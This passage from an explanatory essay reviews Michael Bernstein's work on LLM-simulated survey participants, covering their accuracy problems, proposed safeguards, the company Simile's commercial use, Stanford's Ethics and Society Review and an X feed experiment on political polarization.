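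Across the eight measures, combined simulation closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic simulation and the real participants. It didn't eliminate any of the distortions, and it had no effect on hyper-rationality. Newer models don't necessarily help, since Claude Opus 5.5 narrows the range of answers in demographic simulation much more than GPT-4o did.

### Predicting the results of experiments

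The five experiments compared groups of participants who had read or recalled different things. In one, people read about a nursing home employee who switched patients' medications on purpose or by accident. The participants then chose whether to spend their time on questions of blame. The researchers ran the same experiments on the simulated participants and compared the sizes of the effects.

For combined simulation, the correlation between real and simulated effects was 0.92, but the simulated effects were too large by a median factor of 4.9. Both can be true because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If three real effects are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the simulated ones are 4.9 times as large (0.49, 0.98 and 1.47), the correlation is still a perfect 1.

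Such a simulation could help a researcher choose which of several messages to test first, but it would be a poor guide to how many people to recruit. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so overstating an effect 4.9 times makes a study about 24 times too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a researcher needs about 390 people in each of two groups. A researcher who relied on a simulated effect of 0.98 would recruit only about 18 per group and would miss the real effect more than 90% of the time.

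The correlation is also less certain than it looks, because it is based on five experiments. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval around 0.92 runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. The 2024 version reported 0.98, but one of its five human effects was 9.45 and the others were all below 1. Without that experiment, the correlation falls to about 0.75. In the revision, the largest human effect is 0.90.

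*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, provides much stronger evidence. They had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 experiments. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. In the final version, published in *Nature* in 2026 with slightly different counts, the correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4 was trained, so the model was not just recalling results. However, the predicted effects were consistently too large. The study isn't fully independent of the 1,052-person one, since the sociologist Robb Willer is an author of both.

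GPT-4 did this without any interviews. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, persona simulation also ranked the effects about as well as the simulations that used interviews. Detailed knowledge of individuals may matter little for judging which treatment works better, but it may matter more for avoiding false positives. In the one experiment that had no significant effect on the human participants, the demographic, persona and survey simulations all produced a significant effect, while the interview and combined simulations did not.

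### Tests by other researchers

Pollsters have been less impressed. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Smith added that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Both faults resemble the distortions above. The Pew Research Center also objects on principle, however accurate the simulations become, because pollsters are supposed to ask real people what they think.

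The most detailed challenge is from Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*. A digital twin is a simulation of one person, in this case based on that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and their twins. Many of the questions had never been published, so they could not have been in the model's training data.

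Peng and colleagues scored each answer by how close it was to the real person's, so a twin that answered 6 when the person had answered 5 on a seven-point scale scored 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Twins that knew only demographic facts scored 0.746, the same model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers therefore added almost no accuracy. The twins estimated the average response to a question about as well as a random sample of ten people.

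The extra information helped somewhat in telling people apart. Across people, the correlation between real and simulated answers was 0.20 with the full data and 0.15 with demographics alone. A correlation of 0.20 is weak, but the twins reached it without any real answers to the new questions. In the earlier version of the work, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues calculated that a conventional machine-learning model would need real answers to those questions from about 180 people to do as well.

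These results look much worse than Park and colleagues' partly because the two studies measure accuracy differently. Park and colleagues mostly compute correlations across the questions that one person answers, so a model gets credit for predicting preferences that nearly everyone shares. Peng and colleagues compute them across people for a single question, which is the measure a researcher needs when trying to predict who is likely to buy a product or vote for a candidate. The questions also differ. A person's other GSS answers, or a long interview about their life, help a good deal in predicting their next GSS answer, but much less in predicting how they will react to an unfamiliar experiment.

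Park and colleagues responded in the revision by running several of Peng and colleagues' tests on their own participants. Demographic simulation failed in the same way, matching a simulation with no personal information 75% of the time and the real person only 61%. Combined simulation matched the generic one 64% of the time and the person 73%. So the failure is avoidable, at least on the GSS. But this doesn't show how well the combined simulation would do on Peng and colleagues' new questions, which are closer to what a business or government would want to ask.

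*Position*, the 2025 defense that Bernstein co-wrote, called simulation a promising research method despite these problems. Although three of its authors co-founded a company that sells simulations, the revised study states that its findings do not establish that simulated answers can or should replace human ones. It adds that anyone who needs accurate effect sizes, subgroup results or distributions of opinion should first check that the simulation gets those right.

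Fine-tuning may reduce the distortions further. Bernstein and Park have also worked with Akaash Kolluri on using it to predict the results of experiments. In the 1,052-person study, the fine-tuned model closed a median of 69% of the distortion gap, compared with 53.5% for combined simulation. It needed the rich data, since a model fine-tuned on demographics alone closed only 28%. It also gave nearly everybody the same answer in the economic games. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on their participants' earlier answers and tested it on new studies, it did no better overall than the ordinary model. Fine-tuning seems to work best when the training data resemble the new questions, but a simulation would be most useful for questions nobody has asked yet.

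## What has his work contributed to the oversight of AI and its social effects?

Bernstein and his co-authors have proposed safeguards against inaccurate simulations, which can mislead anyone who relies on them, and against accurate ones, which can imitate people in ways they never agreed to. He has since helped found a company whose work tests those proposals. He also helped create an ethics review for AI research grants at Stanford and worked on an experiment that measured how social media feeds affect political hostility.

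### Safeguards for simulated people

Park, O'Brien and colleagues described four risks of generative agents in their 2023 paper on Smallville. People might become emotionally attached to the agents. An application might act on a wrong inference about what its user wants. Someone could use agents to spread misinformation or to tailor persuasion to each target. Designers might also consult agents instead of the people their designs will affect.

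To limit users' attachment to agents, the researchers proposed that agents disclose that they are programs, and that developers keep them from behaving inappropriately, such as by returning a user's declaration of love. Disclosure stops people from mistaking an agent for a human, but the researchers note that users can become attached to something they know is a program. Restricting the agent's behavior addresses attachment more directly but makes the agent less realistic, since real people do return declarations of love. An agent that keeps someone company probably needs stricter rules than one in a research simulation.

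Bernstein and his colleagues limited the harm from errors by building a game, where a mistake has minor consequences. A business that uses simulated people to decide how to treat real ones doesn't have that protection.

Bernstein and his colleagues proposed that platforms keep an audit log of each agent's inputs and outputs to counter misinformation and persuasion. They acknowledge that a log can't directly prevent misuse, though it can help investigators afterwards and deter people who fear exposure. It doesn't help against someone who runs agents privately and keeps no log. The researchers also hoped that the work of building an agent system, which took them about a year, would discourage some people. They have since lowered that barrier by publishing the code for their interview simulations, including the AI interviewer.

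Their answer to the fourth risk was an unenforced rule that agents should never substitute for real human input. Designers could use the agents early on, when participants are hard to find, or to test theories that would be risky to try on people.

The study of 1,052 people raised new problems because its agents imitate real people. In *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief published by HAI, Park, Zou and colleagues (2025) warn that leaked interviews could do serious harm. Someone could also use an agent for fraud, or make it say something defamatory and attribute the statement to the person it imitates. They suggest keeping a log that lets participants see what their agents are doing, and allowing participants to withdraw their consent later. Funders could make such protections a condition of their grants, and policymakers could set firm limits on simulating people.

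Withdrawing consent would stop further use of an agent, but it can't undo a published result. A withdrawal is also harder to honor once researchers have fine-tuned a model on people's answers. They can delete an interview from a prompt, but training blends many people's answers into the model's internal settings, and the only sure way to remove one person's answers is to retrain the model without them.

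The researchers have been careful with the data they hold. According to the November 2026 revision of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), anyone can download the code and the aggregate results. Academics can apply for the survey answers, with names removed, and for the simulated answers to the same questions. The interviews and the simulations built from them are not public. This makes sense, because two hours of somebody's life story can identify them even without a name. But it protects only the people in the study. No access policy at Stanford can prevent a stranger from pasting someone else's public posts into a language model and asking it to imitate them.

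The brief is less careful about accuracy. Park and colleagues urge policymakers to be critical of analyses that overclaim, yet they lead with the 85% figure and say that interviews consistently reduced bias between groups. Both claims look weaker since the researchers' own revision.

### Can a simulated person take part in research?

William Agnew and colleagues object to replacing human participants with AI at all. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), they reviewed proposals to do so in research and product development, and argued that these conflict with the reasons for involving people: representation, inclusion and understanding.

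This objection would hold even if the simulations were more accurate. A real participant can refuse a question, point out that it is the wrong one, or complain about what the researchers plan to do with the answers. A simulated participant provides answers without giving any real person that influence over the research. A company could simulate people with a rare illness and claim to have consulted them, when none of them knew about it.

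Bernstein and his co-authors accept part of this. They have said since 2022 that simulations should not replace contact with real people, and in the revision Park and colleagues cite Agnew's paper in saying that AI interviews do not replace qualitative research. They defend simulation mainly for use before a study with real people, or when such a study would be too difficult or risky. This defense is good when the alternative is guesswork, as it is for a designer whose forum has no members yet, but poor when the alternative is a survey that somebody would rather not pay for. Cheap simulations make the second situation more common.

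Interviewing the people behind the agents only partly solves the problem. Participants in the 1,052-person study received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Researchers can then ask each simulation any number of new questions, and the participant has no say in what they ask. The proposals for a visible log and for consent that participants can withdraw would give them back some control.

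### Simile and the rule against substitution

Park, Liang and Bernstein now sell simulations through their company, Simile. It raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million, according to The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026). Its clients include the pharmacy and health insurance company CVS Health, the consulting firm Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront. Simile charges partly by the number of people simulated, and reportedly aims to model all eight billion people on earth.

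The Next Web reported that Simile claims an accuracy of 85% to 99%, depending on the group. Srikant Narasimhan, a vice president at CVS, gave a range of 85% to 95% in IT Brew's *How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology* (2026). These figures mean little unless we know what counts as a match and how accurate a simple guess would be. On the General Social Survey, a simple guess was already 75% accurate.

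CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management*, a report on its work with Simile, describes agreement of "up to 95%" with findings the company already had, which is the best result rather than a typical one. CVS also adjusts its agents using past surveys, so the test is demanding only if it excluded the findings being tested from that adjustment. CVS says the simulations also predicted the direction and relative size of new results, which would be better evidence if it published the details. Daily Research News lists CVS's venture capital arm among Simile's investors, so CVS also has an interest in Simile's success.

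It is also unclear whom the simulated customers represent. The Next Web reported that CVS used 400,000 of them to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. CVS Health says it based its agents on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants in over 200 "behavioral scenarios." Those numbers closely match a public dataset that Bernstein and Park helped assemble, which contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 academic experiments (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*).

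CVS does not name its source, but this is probably the same data. If so, most of the people behind its "real customers" answered questions for researchers in fields such as psychology and political science, and gave about seven answers each. The dataset includes their demographic traits but nothing as detailed as a two-hour interview. It can still improve a model: Kolluri and colleagues found that, on studies left out of the training, fine-tuning brought the distribution of predicted answers 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than the same model's predictions without fine-tuning. CVS says it also adds data from its own customers. People who agreed to take part in an academic experiment may not have expected a pharmacy chain to use their answers, even if the data were public.

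The founders have made a clearer promise about their own participants. Park and colleagues state that nobody has used the 1,052 interviews or the simulations built from them commercially, and that nobody will. Stanford holds the data, and the participants consented only to academic research. The Next Web reports that Simile began with two-hour interviews of 1,000 people, so it is either describing a separate set of interviews or confusing the company with the study. CVS confuses the two when it writes that Simile recruited the participants in 2024, and it cites the study's 85% as validation for the product. Simile therefore benefits from the study's reputation even if it never uses the data.

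The revised paper discloses that Park, Liang and Bernstein co-founded Simile, that Robb Willer holds equity in it, and that another author, Jonne Kamphorst, co-founded a simulation company called Prior Foundry. The researchers designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before either company existed, but made the revisions afterwards. Disclosing the conflict of interest doesn't remove it. To their credit, the researchers made the revised paper more cautious than the original, even though they had a financial interest in stronger claims.

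The business appears to respect the 2023 rule against substitution, judging by CVS Health's account of how it uses simulations. CVS Health (2026) says that they "don't replace real-world research" and help it choose what to test. In its longer report, it adds that it relies on live studies for high-stakes choices. Screening early ideas in this way is close to what Park, O'Brien and colleagues recommended.

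Before launching a pet prescription service, CVS used simulated pet owners to develop and test six concepts in three days. It says the research this replaced would have taken two to three months. CVS also asked simulated patients why they weren't taking their medication, and the answers included confusing instructions, anxiety about refills and bad experiences with the service. These reasons are plausible, but a language model could have listed them without any information about CVS's patients.

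CVS argues that simulation spares patients from questions about shame or fear. That is a real benefit, but a model may have little honest testimony on those subjects to learn from. Also, if simulated customers screen out a good idea, no real customer ever sees it, and the company never learns of the mistake. CVS could find out how often this happens by testing a few of the rejected ideas on real people. The Next Web describes the product as a way to survey simulated people instead of doing market research. A client that uses it this way is breaking the rule that three of Simile's founders, including Liang, wrote with colleagues in 2023.

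### Making ethics a condition of funding

Stanford's Institutional Review Board approved the 1,052-person study, but such boards exist to protect the people who take part in research. Under US rules, they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn, such as companies using the method to avoid talking to customers. Many AI projects never go before a board, because they study an algorithm rather than people.

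In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the Ethics and Society Review, a process they created to fill this gap. Researchers who win a grant from HAI can't receive the money until they complete the review. With their application, they submit a statement of the harms their project might cause to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They must also set out principles for reducing those harms and explain how their design follows them. They are also asked to consider what would happen if a company outside their control copied the work.

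HAI first chooses the proposals it wants to fund. At least two faculty members then read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel, which has included philosophers, doctors and computer scientists, meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and asks some of the researchers for changes or a fuller explanation. It then sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI makes the final decision.

One proposal was for AI tutors. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whether a tutor trained to keep students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design for classrooms with a teacher present and to work with experts on educational equity. Another team proposed technology to detect stress at work, which employers could use to monitor staff. The team promised to explain the importance of its privacy protections in every paper. This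 safeguard is weaker because an employer who copies the technology can ignore the advice.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported them all. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the leaders of the small projects. Of those who replied, 58% said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again.

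But 12 of the 35 did not reply, and if the review influenced none of them, the true figure would be a little under 40%. The survey had no comparison group and no record of what the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and a few had applied because of the review. The survey is also not evidence that the changes prevented any harm. The panel approved every project, which is consistent with the aim of improving research rather than blocking it, but leaves open whether the panel would stop a project whose leaders refused to change it.

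The review depends on having a grant to withhold, so it has less influence over a technology once private investors are paying for it, as with Simile. Bernstein helped write the conditions for HAI's grants and a brief for its policy readers, and HAI also helped fund the 1,052-person study.

### Testing a social media feed on real people

An ethics panel has to guess what a technology will do, but researchers can measure the effects of social media by changing what people see. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X, formerly Twitter, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Bernstein is one of the six authors, and *Science* published the final version in 2025.

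The researchers wanted to know whether seeing hostile political posts makes people dislike the other party more. Earlier experiments had mixed results, perhaps because they changed something less specific, such as how many posts people saw from the other side. In the summer of 2024, before the US presidential election, the team recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X, and 1,256 of them completed the study. Each installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and reordered it in about three seconds. This let the team test a change to X's algorithm without access to it.

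A language model picked out the posts about politics, then checked each one for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisanship and a biased view of the facts. Each feature counted for one point, and the researchers classed a post as hostile if it scored four or more. In earlier tests, the model had matched trained human raters about as well as they matched each other.

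The changes ran for a week, after three days in which participants saw their usual feeds. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group and left the other participants' feeds unchanged. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. The day after the experiment ended, all participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

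| Change to the feed | Exposure to hostile posts, compared with control | Warmth toward the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91.2% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | +23.1% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Either effect could be close to zero or about twice as large as the estimate. But the two experiments used different people and moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted. If hostile posts had no effect, results this strong would occur about three times in a thousand when the experiments are combined by a standard method. In short surveys inside the feed, anger and sadness also changed by about four to five points out of 100, though these changes had faded by the final survey.

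Piccardi and colleagues say that two degrees is roughly how much colder Americans have grown toward the other party in three years. This gives a sense of scale, but it compares a lasting national trend with a change measured one day after a week-long experiment, and nobody knows whether that change would last. The participants all used X on a computer, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were political, so the effect may differ for other people or at politically quieter times. The design can't fully separate the effect of hostility from that of politics in general, since moving hostile posts changes how much politics people see.

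Even with those limits, a simulation could not have supplied this evidence. Simulations tend to exaggerate experimental effects, and an error like the 4.9-fold one in the 1,052-person study would turn two degrees into about ten. Earlier studies disagreed, so a model would also have had no settled result to draw on. The experiment relied on a language model to judge posts, but researchers can check those judgments against those of human raters. Mislabeled posts would probably make the effect look smaller, and the researchers would still have measured real people's feelings. Simulated users could be more useful earlier, in helping researchers choose which of many possible feeds to test on people for a week.
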